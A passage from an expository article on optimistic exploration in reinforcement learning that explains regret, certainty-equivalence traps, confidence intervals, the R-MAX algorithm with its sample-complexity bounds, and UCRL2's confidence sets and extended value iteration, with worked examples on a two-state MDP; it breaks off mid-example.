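# Optimism under uncertainty in reinforcement learning: confidence intervals, the most optimistic model, and wasted exploration in parameterized Markov decision processes

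## What does it mean to learn an unknown environment while being scored on every step?

Reinforcement learning is the study of how an agent can learn to act well by acting and receiving rewards. In the version discussed here, the agent starts without knowing how its environment responds, has no practice period, and is scored on every step. It has to use some steps to find out what its actions do (exploration) and others to take the action that already looks best (exploitation).

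One long-standing answer is optimism in the face of uncertainty. The agent considers every model of the environment that is still consistent with its data, picks the one in which it could earn the most reward, and acts as if that model were true. Three well-known algorithms use this idea and have proven guarantees: R-MAX, by Ronen Brafman and Moshe Tennenholtz; UCRL2, which Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010) presented in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*; and a successor to UCRL2 by Bartlett and Tewari (2012), in *REGAL*. All three learn about each action in each state separately. Gopalan and Mannor (2015), in *Thompson Sampling for Learning Parameterized Markov Decision Processes*, objected that this wastes information when a few hidden quantities determine the whole environment. Their objection could apply to optimism itself or only to learning about each action in each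 state separately.

### States, policies and regret

The usual model of the environment is a Markov decision process, or MDP. It has states, actions, rewards, and fixed probabilities of moving to each next state, which depend only on the current state and the action taken there. One action taken in one state is a state-action pair. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the agent can see which state it is in. Here is an MDP small enough to work by hand:

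| State | Action | Reward | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| poor | stay | 0.5 | poor |
| poor | move | 0.4 | rich with probability 0.1, otherwise poor |
| rich | stay | 1 | rich |
| rich | move | 0.4 | poor |

A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state, so this MDP has four of them. The best one moves when poor and stays when rich. Starting poor, it needs ten attempts on average to reach the rich state, and then it earns 1 per step. Its average reward, the long-run reward per step, is 1, because the effect of the slow start shrinks to zero as the number of steps grows. An agent that starts poor and always stays has an average reward of 0.5.

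Regret is the reward an optimal policy would be expected to collect over $T$ steps minus the reward the learner collected. Jaksch and colleagues instead use $T$ times the optimal average reward as the benchmark, which differs from the optimal policy's expected total by an amount that does not grow with $T$. By this measure, even the best policy has an expected regret of 6 when it starts poor (ten steps, each 0.6 short of 1). Staying poor forever gives a regret of $0.5T$, or 500 after a thousand steps. If regret grows more slowly than $T$, the learner's average reward approaches the optimum.

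Regret compares the learner's reward with what the optimal policy would have earned, not with the best the learner could do from wherever it has ended up. An earlier definition by Strehl and Littman, for discounted rewards (where later rewards count for less), makes the comparison from the states the learner actually visits. Jaksch and colleagues point out that if only immediate reward counts, a learner can have zero regret by that definition without ever reaching the states with good rewards. Discounting also gives early losses the most weight, whereas an undiscounted learner can recover from its "youthful mistakes", as Kearns and Singh (2002) note in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*.

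In a tabular MDP, each state-action pair has its own unknown transition probabilities, unrelated to the others, so the agent learns nothing about one pair by observing another. In a parameterized MDP, a parameter, often low-dimensional, determines all the transition probabilities. Gopalan and Mannor give the example of a queue whose only unknown is the packet arrival rate.

A learning algorithm is a rule that takes the whole history and returns the next action. It is deterministic if the same history always gives the same action. R-MAX, UCRL2 and REGAL are deterministic if they break ties in a fixed way, although the environment they act in is random. Thompson sampling, the method that Gopalan and Mannor favour, draws a model at random and follows the best policy for that model for a while, so the same history can lead to different actions.

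### How the best guess can lock in a bad action

The obvious way to learn is to estimate the transition probabilities from the data, compute the best policy for those estimates, follow it, and update the estimates. Control theorists call this certainty equivalence because the agent treats its estimates as if they were certain.

Suppose an agent in the two-state MDP knows everything except the chance of crossing from poor to rich. It tries *move* once and remains poor, which happens nine times in ten. It now estimates the chance as zero, so moving would reduce its reward by 0.1 per step with no benefit, and it stays. Staying produces no data about moving, so the estimate never changes, and the agent loses 0.5 per step forever. A longer trial period makes this less likely but does not rule it out. Ten attempts all fail with probability 0.35.

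The same trap can occur with a single state, where the problem becomes a multi-armed bandit and each action is an "arm" with an unknown mean reward. Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, recall the textbook case: each arm gets one trial, the best arm happens to return 0 and another returns 1, and the greedy agent never tries the best arm again. They characterize when such failures happen in terms of decoys. A decoy is a model whose best arm is not truly the best, but which gives the correct mean reward for that arm. If the greedy agent considers a decoy possible and starts with one trial per arm, there is a positive probability that it plays the decoy's best arm forever, so its expected regret grows in proportion to time. In the two-state example, "*Move* never works" is the analogous model, since it gives the correct reward for staying.

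That probability can be very small in the general bound, so the result alone does not show that greedy agents usually fail. Results are stronger for ordinary bandits, where no relation between the arms is known. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026) reports proofs that the greedy agent still has a substantial chance of failing even when it starts with many samples.

The problem lies in how the data are collected rather than in the planning step. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, shows that certainty equivalence makes nearly the best possible use of data in discounted tabular MDPs. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, describe similar results for agents that can sample any state-action pair at will. But when the agent's own choices determine which data it gets, planning on the estimates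 alone lacks exploration, as Chen and colleagues point out.

Control theorists knew this by the 1970s, a history that *Optimistic World Models* (Mete, Sheikh and colleagues, 2026) describes. In 1974 Petr Mandl proved that certainty equivalence finds the true model if any two candidate models differ at every state-action pair. Tabular MDPs fail this condition badly, because two models can agree everywhere except at one pair that the agent never tries. The queue comes much closer to meeting it, since every transition gives information about the arrival rate. The amount of deliberate exploration an agent needs therefore depends on the structure of the environment.

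Without Mandl's condition, Borkar and Varaiya showed in 1979, the agent is only sure to learn what happens under the policy it settles on. Write $\hat p$ for its final model, $\hat\pi$ for the policy that is best under $\hat p$, $p^*$ and $\pi^*$ for the true model and its best policy, and $J$ for average reward. Then

$$J(\hat p,\hat\pi)=J(p^*,\hat\pi)\le J(p^*,\pi^*).$$

The equality holds because the agent keeps collecting data about $\hat\pi$, so the model gets that policy's value right. The inequality holds because no policy does better than the true optimum. Together they imply that the final model never overestimates the optimal value, though it may well underestimate it. When an estimate is too high, the agent tries the action and the resulting data correct the estimate, but when it is too low, the agent avoids the action and never collects the data that would correct it.

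If the lasting errors are all in one direction, a bias in the opposite direction should help. In 1982, Kumar and Becker proposed fitting the model with an added bonus for models whose best policy earns more. The weight on the bonus shrinks to zero, but more slowly than $1/t$, so that it overcomes the pessimistic bias without outweighing the data. Mete and colleagues count this method among the first solutions to the problem.

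### Acting on the upper limit

Optimism in its modern form needs a statement of how wrong an estimate might be. The simplest comes from Hoeffding's inequality, here in the form given by the textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025). Take $n$ independent observations between 0 and 1 with true mean $\mu$ and observed mean $\hat\mu$. Then

$$P\big(|\hat\mu-\mu|\ge\varepsilon\big)\le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

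Set the right-hand side equal to a chosen error probability $\delta$ and solve for $\varepsilon$. The result is an interval around $\hat\mu$ with half-width

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}},$$

which misses the true mean with probability at most $\delta$. Halving the width takes four times as many observations. Asking for a smaller $\delta$ is cheap, because $\delta$ enters only through a logarithm.

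Suppose $\delta=0.05$ and a learner has tried two actions. Action A has an average reward of 0.5 over 100 trials, with a half-width of 0.14, so its upper limit is about 0.64. Action B has an average reward of 0.4 over 4 trials, with a half-width of 0.68, so its upper limit is 1.08. This is above the highest possible reward, so the data have not yet ruled out any high value for B. A learner using certainty equivalence picks A because its average is higher, while an optimistic learner picks B because its upper limit is higher.

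If B's true mean is 0.7, the agent has found an action that yields 0.2 more reward per step than A, which the greedy agent might never have tried again. If B keeps averaging about 0.4, its upper limit drops below A's at the 34th trial. By then the agent has made 30 extra trials and lost roughly 0.1 on each, or about 3 units of reward in total. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) makes the general argument that an action has a high upper limit either because its rewards have been high or because the agent has hardly tried it, and that both are good reasons to choose it.

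Optimism also limits how much the agent can lose on each choice. As long as every interval contains its true mean, the best action's true mean is no higher than its upper limit, which is no higher than the upper limit of the action the agent picked. The picked action's true mean is no lower than its lower limit, so the agent loses at most the width of that action's interval. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) states this as the basic property of optimistic choice. Regret proofs for optimistic algorithms mostly consist of adding up these widths as they shrink.

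A real algorithm has to change two details of the example. First, Hoeffding's inequality assumes that $n$ is fixed in advance, but a learner's trial counts depend on the rewards it has seen. The standard fix is to split $\delta$ among all possible counts so that the intervals hold for all of them at once. For counts up to 100, this makes each interval 50% wider. Second, the example keeps $\delta$ at 0.05 forever. *Bandit Social Learning* (2023) shows that intervals of constant confidence leave a constant probability of getting stuck on the worse arm. Optimistic algorithms therefore let the intervals for actions they are not trying widen slowly, with the logarithm of time.

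The same reasoning applies to whole models. After ten failed attempts to leave the poor state, Hoeffding's upper limit on the chance of crossing is still 0.43. In a model with that chance, the agent can earn an average reward of 1, so the optimistic agent keeps moving, and in the true MDP it gets across.

If crossing were impossible, the upper limit on its probability would shrink with every failure but never reach zero. Any positive chance of crossing, however small, would imply a long-run average reward of 1, so the agent would keep trying forever and lose 0.1 per step. Optimism about average reward corrects itself only in environments where the agent can reach the good states.

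### Diameter and bias span

Theorists therefore limit their guarantees to certain kinds of environments. An MDP is communicating if, for any two states, some policy leads from the first to the second. It is weakly communicating if the same holds within one group of states and the process eventually leaves all the other states for good, whatever the policy. Bartlett and Tewari explain that some such condition is needed because, in a general MDP, the agent may get stuck in a state from which it cannot reach the best rewards. It may even have got there by trying an action whose effects it could not predict or undo.

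The diameter, $D$, measures how long it can take to recover from a wrong turn. It is the expected number of steps the fastest policy needs to get from one state to another, for the pair of states where this number is largest. In the example, getting from poor to rich takes ten steps on average and getting back takes one, so $D=10$. An MDP is communicating exactly when its diameter is finite. Kearns and Singh use a similar two-state process to show that some dependence on travel time is unavoidable, since no learner can collect rewards in a state before reaching it.

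The bias span is the largest difference in total future reward between two starting states under optimal play. Starting poor rather than rich earns 0.6 less on each of ten steps, so the span is 6. With rewards between 0 and 1, the span cannot exceed the diameter $D$, because an agent in the worse state can always reach the better one in at most $D$ steps on average, losing at most 1 on each step.

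The span can be far smaller than the diameter. If *move* led out of the rich state only once in a thousand attempts, the diameter would be 1,000 but the span would still be 6, because an optimal policy never uses *move* there. Adding a start-up state that gives a reward of 1, leads to the poor state and can never be revisited would make the MDP weakly communicating, with an infinite diameter and a span that is still 6. UCRL2's guarantee depends on the diameter, and REGAL's depends on the span.

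### Regret bounds and step counts

Older guarantees bounded the number of steps an agent needs before its return is within $\varepsilon$ of a target. Kearns and Singh gave the first algorithm for general MDPs for which this number is polynomial in the size of the problem, and R-MAX has the same type of guarantee. A regret bound instead limits the total loss over $T$ steps, no matter when the loss occurs.

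We can use a regret bound to calculate how many steps are enough to bring the average loss per step below a target $\varepsilon$. If regret after $T$ steps is at most $C\sqrt T$, the average loss is at most $C/\sqrt T$, which falls below $\varepsilon$ once $T$ exceeds $C^2/\varepsilon^2$. The bound alone does not determine which policy to keep at the end. In the episodic setting, where the environment restarts after a fixed number of steps, Chen and colleagues choose one at random from the policies the learner used.

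Converting a step count into a regret bound gives a weaker result. With a fixed $\varepsilon$, the agent can still lose $\varepsilon$ on every later step, so its regret can grow in proportion to $T$. The agent can do better by choosing $\varepsilon$ to suit the length of the run. The bounds for R-MAX and for Kearns and Singh's algorithm grow as $1/\varepsilon^3$, so over $T$ steps the best attainable $\varepsilon$ is of order $T^{-1/3}$, and the total loss is of order $T^{2/3}$. Jaksch and colleagues use this conversion to compare the older results with their own, whose regret grows as $\sqrt T$. Over a million steps, ignoring constants, the loss is 10,000 for the older results and 1,000 for theirs.

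## How does R-MAX make an agent explore by assuming the best?

R-MAX grew out of E3 ("explicit explore or exploit"), an algorithm Kearns and Singh designed for an agent that plans a fixed number of steps ahead. We write this number as $H$ to distinguish it from $T$, the number of steps in the whole run.

E3 sorts states into known and unknown. In an unknown state, the agent takes whichever action it has tried least often there. Once it has tried every action in a state often enough to estimate the transition probabilities accurately, the state becomes known. The number of states is finite, so the agent cannot keep visiting unknown states for long before one of them becomes known.

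In a known state, the agent computes two plans using a partial model that contains the known states and one extra state, which represents all other states and has no exit. In the first version of the model, the extra state gives no reward, so the best plan collects as much reward as possible without leaving the known states. In the second version, only the extra state gives reward, so the best plan maximizes the chance of leaving the known states. The agent follows the first plan if its return is close to the optimum and the second plan otherwise. Kearns and Singh prove that one of the two always works. If the optimal policy collects much more reward than any policy can within the known states, it must leave them fairly often, so the second plan can leave them too.

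This comparison requires the agent to know the optimal return in advance. Kearns and Singh also give a version that doesn't, in which the agent explores whenever its chance of leaving the known states within $H$ steps exceeds a threshold. This agent, however, explores every state it can reach in reasonable time before it exploits anything.

### One plan instead of two

In *R-max*, Brafman and Tennenholtz (2002) merged the two plans into one. They kept the real rewards in the known part of the model and gave the extra state the highest possible reward, $R_{\max}$, on every step. An agent that maximizes reward in this model goes to unknown states if the imagined reward there exceeds what it can earn in known states, and otherwise stays in the known states. Because the same plan covers both cases, the agent never has to decide separately whether to explore.

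For an MDP with $S$ states and $A$ actions, the algorithm runs as follows:

1. Start with a model in which every state-action pair pays $R_{\max}$ and leads with certainty to a fictitious state, where every action pays $R_{\max}$ forever. Mark every pair unknown.
2. Compute the plan that earns the most over the next $H$ steps in this model. Follow it for $H$ steps or until a pair becomes known.
3. On the first visit to a pair, enter its reward in the model (the algorithm takes rewards to be fixed). On every visit, record which state came next.
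4. When a pair has $K_1$ recorded visits, mark it known and replace its jump to the fictitious state with the observed frequencies. Then compute a new plan.

Brafman and Tennenholtz wrote R-MAX for zero-sum stochastic games, in which an adversary also acts. An MDP is the special case where the adversary has only one action. They dropped the explicit choice between exploring and exploiting because an adversary can block an agent that has decided to explore.

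Until a state-action pair has been visited $K_1$ times, R-MAX's model assumes that it leads to the fictitious state. At visit $K_1$, the algorithm replaces that assumption with the observed frequencies and treats them as final. It has no confidence intervals that narrow with each visit.

The example with a poor and a rich state shows how much reward the agent can lose this way. Suppose the agent knows the rewards but not where the actions lead, and $K_1$ is 1,000. It starts poor, where the reward is 0.5 for staying and 0.4 for moving. In its model both actions lead to the fictitious state, so staying looks better by 0.1, and the agent stays 1,000 times, although the outcome is the same every time. It then updates its model to show that staying keeps it poor, and starts trying to move. It reaches the rich state after about ten attempts and remains there. It has lost 500 units of reward by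 staying and about 6 while trying to move.

A smaller $K_1$ would reduce the first loss but could leave the agent stuck, like the greedy agent. With $K_1=10$, all ten attempts to cross fail with probability 0.35. If they do, the algorithm marks the pair as known with an estimated crossing probability of zero, and the agent stays poor forever. With $K_1=100$, the chance that every attempt fails is less than 1 in 30,000.

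### Why the agent must either earn or learn

The central result about R-MAX is the "implicit explore or exploit" lemma. Assume for the moment that the model has exactly the right probabilities for every known pair. Then for any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, at least one of two things is true of the agent's current plan:

- its expected average reward over the next $H$ steps is within $\alpha$ of the best possible, or
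- it reaches an unknown pair within those $H$ steps with probability at least $\alpha/R_{\max}$.

The proof compares the true MDP, $M$, with the agent's model, $M_L$, in which the unknown pairs lead to the fictitious state. Let $\pi$ be the agent's plan, $\pi^*$ the best $H$-step policy in the true MDP, and $U$ the expected average reward over $H$ steps. Then

$$U_{M_L}(\pi)\ \ge\ U_{M_L}(\pi^*)\ \ge\ U_M(\pi^*).$$

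The first inequality holds because $\pi$ is the best policy in the model. The second holds because every policy has at least as high a value in the model as in the true MDP. So the value the agent expects from $\pi$ is at least the true optimum.

Now let $p$ be the probability that $\pi$, followed in the true MDP, reaches an unknown pair within $H$ steps. On any path that avoids unknown pairs, the model and the true MDP agree about both the rewards and the probability of the path. They can disagree only on the other paths, and there by at most $R_{\max}$. Therefore

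$$U_{M_L}(\pi)-U_M(\pi)\ \le\ p\,R_{\max},$$

and putting the two lines together gives

$$U_M(\pi)\ \ge\ U_M(\pi^*)-p\,R_{\max}.$$

If the plan's probability $p$ of reaching an unknown pair is below $\alpha/R_{\max}$, the plan is within $\alpha$ of optimal. Otherwise, the agent has a decent chance of reaching such a pair and learning from it. For example, with $R_{\max}=1$ and $\alpha=0.05$, a plan more than 0.05 below the optimum has at least a 5% chance of reaching an unknown pair.

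Optimistic starting values were already popular when Brafman and Tennenholtz proved this, but mostly as a trick that seemed to work. They mention a well-known survey that listed the idea under "Ad-Hoc Techniques".

### From estimated probabilities to the theorem

In reality the probabilities for known pairs are estimates. The simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced and Brafman and Tennenholtz sharpened, limits the damage. If every estimated transition probability is within

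$$\frac{\varepsilon}{S\,H\,R_{\max}}$$

of the true one, then the average reward of any policy over $H$ steps differs by at most $\varepsilon$ between the model and the true MDP.

The proof replaces the true probabilities with the estimated ones one step at a time. Each replacement changes the probabilities of up to $S$ next states, so it shifts the probabilities of whole paths by at most $\varepsilon/(HR_{\max})$ in total. After $H$ replacements the shift is at most $\varepsilon/R_{\max}$, and no path has an average reward above $R_{\max}$.

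The two lemmas bound the time spent exploring. The agent can make at most $SAK_1$ visits to unknown pairs before every pair is known. Each time it follows a plan that is not near-optimal, it makes such a visit with probability of order $\varepsilon/R_{\max}$, so it follows at most on the order of $SAK_1R_{\max}/\varepsilon$ such plans. After that, it only has to run long enough for good rewards to outweigh the poor ones from exploring.

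With probability at least $1-\delta$, R-MAX provably achieves an average reward within $2\varepsilon$ of optimal after a number of steps polynomial in $S$, $A$, $H$, $1/\varepsilon$ and $1/\delta$. The $2\varepsilon$ covers estimation errors, unlucky rewards, and reward lost while exploring. "Optimal" here means the best average reward of any policy that gets close to its long-run average within $H$ steps.

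### How far ahead must the agent plan?

The $\varepsilon$-return mixing time of a policy is the smallest number of steps after which its average reward stays within $\varepsilon$ of its long-run average, whatever the starting state. The guarantee covers the optimal policy only if $H$ is at least that policy's mixing time, and R-MAX takes this mixing time as an input.

An agent with a shorter horizon can miss the benefit of a good action. In the two-state example, an agent that plans two steps ahead stays poor even with a perfect model. Moving lowers the immediate reward by 0.1, and the 10% chance of earning an extra 0.5 on the next step is worth only 0.05.

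In that example, an agent following the optimal policy loses 6 units of reward on average before it becomes rich. Its average reward over the first $t$ steps is therefore about $6/t$ below 1, so the mixing time is 60 steps for $\varepsilon=0.1$ and about 600 for $\varepsilon=0.01$. Jaksch and colleagues note more generally that an MDP with diameter $D$ can easily have a mixing time of about $D/\varepsilon$. With a stricter target, the agent must therefore plan further ahead as well as estimate more precisely.

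An agent that does not know the mixing time can run the algorithm with $H=1$, then $H=2$, and so on. Once $H$ passes the true value, every later run is near-optimal, and these runs eventually make up for the earlier losses. But the agent never finds out when this happens, so $H$ keeps growing. Jaksch and colleagues object that the bounds eventually become exponential in the true mixing time. Brafman and Tennenholtz had acknowledged that planning would eventually take exponential time, but thought this a minor problem because it arises only after exponentially many steps of good behaviour.

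The algorithm also needs $R_{\max}$ in advance. Brafman and Tennenholtz suggest starting with a guess and raising it whenever the agent receives a reward at least that high. They admit that this needs a proof, since a guess that is too low may not give the agent enough reason to explore.

### How many visits does the theorem require?

For an MDP, the number of visits after which a pair becomes known is

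$$K_1=\max\left\{\left\lceil\left(\frac{4SHR_{\max}}{\varepsilon}\right)^{3}\right\rceil,\ \left\lceil-6\ln^3\frac{\delta}{6SA}\right\rceil\right\}+1.$$

In a small problem with 10 states, 2 actions, $H=10$, $R_{\max}=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the first term is $4000^3$, or $6.4\times10^{10}$. The second is a few thousand for $\delta=0.05$, so it makes no difference. The agent may need $1.28\times10^{12}$ visits before it has marked all 20 state-action pairs as known, which would take about 40 years at a thousand steps per second.

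Much of this comes from a loose proof. In this problem, the proof's use of the simulation lemma requires estimating each probability to within 0.0005. Hoeffding's inequality guarantees this accuracy for all 200 probabilities after about 20 million visits per pair, some 3,000 times fewer than $K_1$. Kearns and Singh's original proof was even looser, with a visit count that grows as the fourth power of $SHR_{\max}/\varepsilon$. They wrote that they had made no serious attempt to reduce their bounds.

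The theorem therefore describes how the required number of steps grows with the size of the problem, which is polynomially rather than exponentially. Brafman and Tennenholtz did not present it as a guide to practice, and said they had "little intuition" about how well R-MAX would perform. They also noted that the number of states is usually exponential in the number of variables that describe a state, so even a polynomial bound is of little use. They expected that practical algorithms would have to exploit the structure of the state space.

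Later analyses tightened the bounds. Kakade (2003), in *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning*, removed the mixing time by comparing the agent with the best it could do from its current state over a chosen horizon. Because the horizon is part of the benchmark, there is no unknown property of the environment to guess. He proved that a modified R-MAX falls short of this benchmark on at most a polynomial number of steps, however long it runs. With the horizon and accuracy held fixed, the bound grows as $S^2A$, which is roughly the number of transition probabilities in a tabular MDP. This benchmark shares the weakness of Strehl and Littman's definition of regret.

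Strehl, Li and Littman (2009), in *Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs*, analysed R-MAX for discounted rewards, where a reward $t$ steps away counts for $\gamma^t$ of its value and the effective horizon is about $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps. With rewards between 0 and 1, the visits needed per pair are of order

$$\frac{S+\ln(SA/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^4}.$$

For 10 states, 2 actions, $\gamma=0.9$, $\delta=0.05$ and an allowed loss equivalent to 0.1 per step over ten steps, this comes to 160,000 visits, times a constant that the proof doesn't specify. Part of the saving comes from bounding the total error in each pair's transition probabilities rather than requiring every probability to be accurate. The agent falls short on a total of order $S^2A/(\varepsilon^3(1-\gamma)^6)$ steps, ignoring logarithms.

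R-MAX normally assumes that every unfamiliar state-action pair leads to the maximum reward at every later step. Strehl and colleagues also show that prior knowledge can reduce the exploration this causes. If the agent starts with a tighter upper limit on the value of each pair, it almost never tries a pair whose limit is more than $\varepsilon$ below the value of the best action in that state, and the bound counts only the remaining pairs.

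### R-MAX in experiments

In *V-MAX*, Rao and Whiteson (2012) tested R-MAX on two small problems for 25,000 steps per run. They chose the visit threshold, at most 2,000, by trial and error rather than from a theorem. One problem, SixArms, has a central state with six actions. Each action may lead to a different outer state, and the most rewarding outer state is the hardest to reach. Rao and Whiteson cite earlier experiments on SixArms in which R-MAX did better than E3 and an agent that explores by occasionally acting at random. But R-MAX did worse than model-based interval estimation (MBIE), which gives each state-action pair a bonus that shrinks with every visit.

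Rao and Whiteson blame R-MAX's poor results on the data it ignores. Their example has one state and two actions, one that always gives no reward and one that always gives the maximum. Without prior information that rewards are fixed, R-MAX treats the two actions as equally good until it has tried one of them often enough to reach the threshold.

Rao and Whiteson's own algorithm, V-MAX, removes this delay. After $n$ of the required $m$ visits, it gives weight $n/m$ to the value estimated from the data and weight $1-n/m$ to the maximum possible value. It earned far more reward than R-MAX on both problems. Rao and Whiteson also proved the same bound for V-MAX that Strehl and colleagues had proved for R-MAX, so ignoring the early data does not improve the guarantee.

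A variant called MoR-MAX has the strongest bound of the four algorithms compared, but it earned the least reward on SixArms. It keeps collecting fresh batches of $m$ visits and may replace its estimates after each one, so a single unlucky batch can make a good action look useless. Avoiding that takes a larger $m$, which means more exploration at the start. Results on two small problems are not enough to rank these algorithms in general, but they show that the order of the bounds is a poor predictor of performance.

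### What a fixed target costs in regret

Jaksch and colleagues derive regret of order $T^{2/3}$ "at the best" from such guarantees, because the step counts grow as $1/\varepsilon^3$. In the later analyses, the cube comes from two factors. Estimating a probability to within an error of order $\varepsilon$ takes about $1/\varepsilon^2$ visits. By the explore-or-exploit lemma, a plan that is not near-optimal may reach an unknown pair with probability only about $\varepsilon$, so each visit can take $1/\varepsilon$ plans.

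Several things can make the exponent worse than $2/3$. In the original proof, $K_1$ alone already grows as $1/\varepsilon^3$, and a mixing time of $D/\varepsilon$ adds further factors of $1/\varepsilon$. The bounds of Kakade and of Strehl and colleagues avoid the mixing time, but they count bad steps, each of which may cost a full unit of reward, while every other step may still cost $\varepsilon$. Even if we ignore the difference between their benchmarks and regret, the total is about

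$$\frac{C}{\varepsilon^3}+\varepsilon T,$$

where $C$ depends on the size of the problem. The best choice of $\varepsilon$ is of order $T^{-1/4}$, which gives a total of order $T^{3/4}$. Over a million steps, ignoring constants, that is about 32,000 units of reward, compared with 10,000 for $T^{2/3}$.

All these figures are for an agent that knows $T$ and picks $\varepsilon$ to suit it. Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill (2017), in *UBEV*, explain that algorithms built around one target accuracy usually stop exploring once they reach it, and so may never find the optimal policy. Their algorithm is for environments that restart after a fixed number of steps, and it has no target accuracy. Its confidence intervals keep shrinking as data come in, and its bound on the number of bad episodes holds for every $\varepsilon$ at once. They use this to derive a regret bound that grows as $\sqrt T$, the same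 rate UCRL2 had already achieved without restarts.

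## How does UCRL2 find the most optimistic model that its data allow?

UCRL2 keeps confidence intervals for every state-action pair, which narrow as it visits the pair more often. It plans in the most rewarding model that all the intervals allow, without using a visit threshold or a target accuracy.

Leslie Kaelbling's interval estimation, a method for bandits, picks the arm whose confidence interval has the highest upper end. MBIE, the algorithm that beat R-MAX on SixArms, extends the method to whole MDPs with discounted rewards. Strehl and Littman published a preliminary analysis of MBIE in 2005 and the full version in 2008, in *An analysis of model-based Interval Estimation for Markov Decision Processes*. Auer and Ortner's *Logarithmic Online Regret Bounds for Undiscounted Reinforcement Learning* (2006) presented UCRL, a similar algorithm for average reward. UCRL assumes that the agent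 can get from any state to any other whatever policy it follows, whereas UCRL2 only needs the MDP to be communicating.

### One episode, step by step

UCRL2 divides its run into episodes and follows one policy throughout each. Nothing restarts between episodes, and their lengths depend on the data. The agent knows the $S$ states and $A$ actions. Its only setting is the error probability $\delta$. An episode that begins at step $t$ goes as follows:

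1. For each pair $(s,a)$, count the earlier visits $N(s,a)$, add up the rewards they gave, and count how often each next state followed.
2. Divide by $N(s,a)$ to get the average reward $\hat r(s,a)$ and the observed frequencies of the next states, $\hat p(\cdot|s,a)$.
3. Form the confidence set. It contains every MDP whose mean rewards $\tilde r$ and transition probabilities $\tilde p$ satisfy, for every pair,

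$$|\tilde r(s,a)-\hat r(s,a)|\le\sqrt{\frac{7\log(2SAt/\delta)}{2N(s,a)}},$$

$$\|\tilde p(\cdot|s,a)-\hat p(\cdot|s,a)\|_1\le\sqrt{\frac{14\,S\log(2At/\delta)}{N(s,a)}}.$$

4. Find a model in this set, and a policy for it, whose average reward is within $1/\sqrt t$ of the highest that any policy earns in any model in the set.
5. Follow that policy until the agent reaches a state where it has already taken the policy's action as often in this episode as in all earlier episodes together. Then start the next episode.

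The logarithms are natural, and a pair with no visits counts as having one, so that the formulas never divide by zero. The double bars with a subscript 1 stand for the L1 distance, which is the sum of the absolute differences over all next states. The distance between the laws (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), for example, is 0.1 + 0 + 0.1 = 0.2. ("Law" here means a full set of next-state probabilities for one pair.)

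### Where the two radii come from

The radius for rewards is Hoeffding's inequality with a very small error probability. The radius for transitions also follows from Hoeffding's inequality, with one more step. Take any group of next states. The observed frequency of landing in that group is an average of zeros and ones, so Hoeffding's inequality limits its error. The L1 distance between the observed and true laws is exactly twice the largest such error over all groups. Leaving out the empty group and the group of all states, there are $2^S-2$ groups, and adding up their error probabilities gives

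$$P\big(\|\hat p-p\|_1\ge\varepsilon\big)\le(2^S-2)\,e^{-N\varepsilon^2/2}.$$

Solving for $\varepsilon$ puts $2^S$ inside a logarithm, so the L1 radius contains a factor of $S$ under the square root and grows only as $\sqrt S$. UCRL instead had a separate interval for each transition probability, and the total error that $S$ such intervals allow grows in proportion to $S$.

The 7 and the 14 come from the error probability that Jaksch and colleagues chose for each interval, which shrinks as $1/t^7$. Taking the logarithm turns the exponent into a factor of 7. One power of $t$ is needed because $N$ is not fixed in advance, and the other six make late failures so rare that they hardly affect the total regret. At step $t$, the true MDP lies outside the confidence set with probability below $\delta/(15t^6)$.

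These intervals are wide. Two probability distributions are at most 2 apart in L1 distance, so a radius of 2 or more rules out nothing. In an MDP with 10 states and 2 actions, with $\delta=0.05$, a state-action pair needs 637 visits by step one million before its transition interval excludes any distribution. Reducing the radius to 0.2 at that step takes about 64,000 visits. In *Tightening Exploration in Upper Confidence Reinforcement Learning*, Bourel, Maillard and Talebi (2020) wrote that UCRL2 and its variants had remained "mostly theoretical" because even in simple environments they go through long burn-in phases before any learning shows. Their UCRL3 keeps the structure of UCRL2 and tightens the confidence sets.

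### Choosing the model and the policy together

The confidence set contains infinitely many models, so the agent can't solve them one by one. Jaksch and colleagues instead make the choice of model part of the action. They define one large MDP with the same states, where each action combines an ordinary action with a plausible mean reward and a plausible transition law for that action.

A policy in the large MDP picks one such combination in every state, so it specifies an ordinary policy and the part of a model that this policy uses. (For the state-action pairs it doesn't use, any plausible law will do, such as the observed frequencies.) Conversely, any model in the confidence set, together with any policy for it, corresponds to a policy in the large MDP. The best policy in the large MDP therefore gives the agent both an optimistic model and the best policy for that model.

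To find it, UCRL2 uses extended value iteration. Ordinary value iteration computes the most reward the agent can expect from each state over one step, then over two steps, and so on, each time using the previous answer. The extended version starts with $u_0(s)=0$ for every state and repeats

$$u_{i+1}(s)=\max_a\Big\{\tilde r(s,a)+\max_{p}\sum_{s'}p(s')\,u_i(s')\Big\},$$

where $\tilde r(s,a)$ is now the upper end of the reward interval and $p$ ranges over the plausible laws for the pair $(s,a)$. The only addition is the inner maximum.

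The inner maximum is easy to compute because the confidence set constrains each state-action pair separately, so the law the agent picks for one pair doesn't restrict the plausible laws for the others. When the algorithm updates a state, the values $u_i$ of the next states are already known, so the search over whole models splits into $SA$ small searches, one per pair. The algorithm sorts the states by value once for all the searches, and each search then takes $O(S)$ operations. An iteration therefore takes $O(S^2A)$ operations, the same order as ordinary value iteration. If the pairs shared a parameter, the best law for one could rule out the best law for another, and the search would no longer split in this way.

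After many iterations, each further iteration increases $u_i$ by about the same amount in every state, and that amount is the optimistic average reward. UCRL2 stops when the largest and smallest increases differ by less than $1/\sqrt t$, which guarantees the accuracy that step 4 requires. Ordinary value iteration can fail to converge when the best policy moves through the states in a fixed cycle. Extended value iteration avoids this because the inner maximum always gives the most valuable state some probability of transitioning to itself.

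### The inner step

Suppose a state-action pair has three possible next states with observed frequencies 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and current values 10, 5 and 0, and the radius is 0.2. The expected value under the observed frequencies is 6.5.

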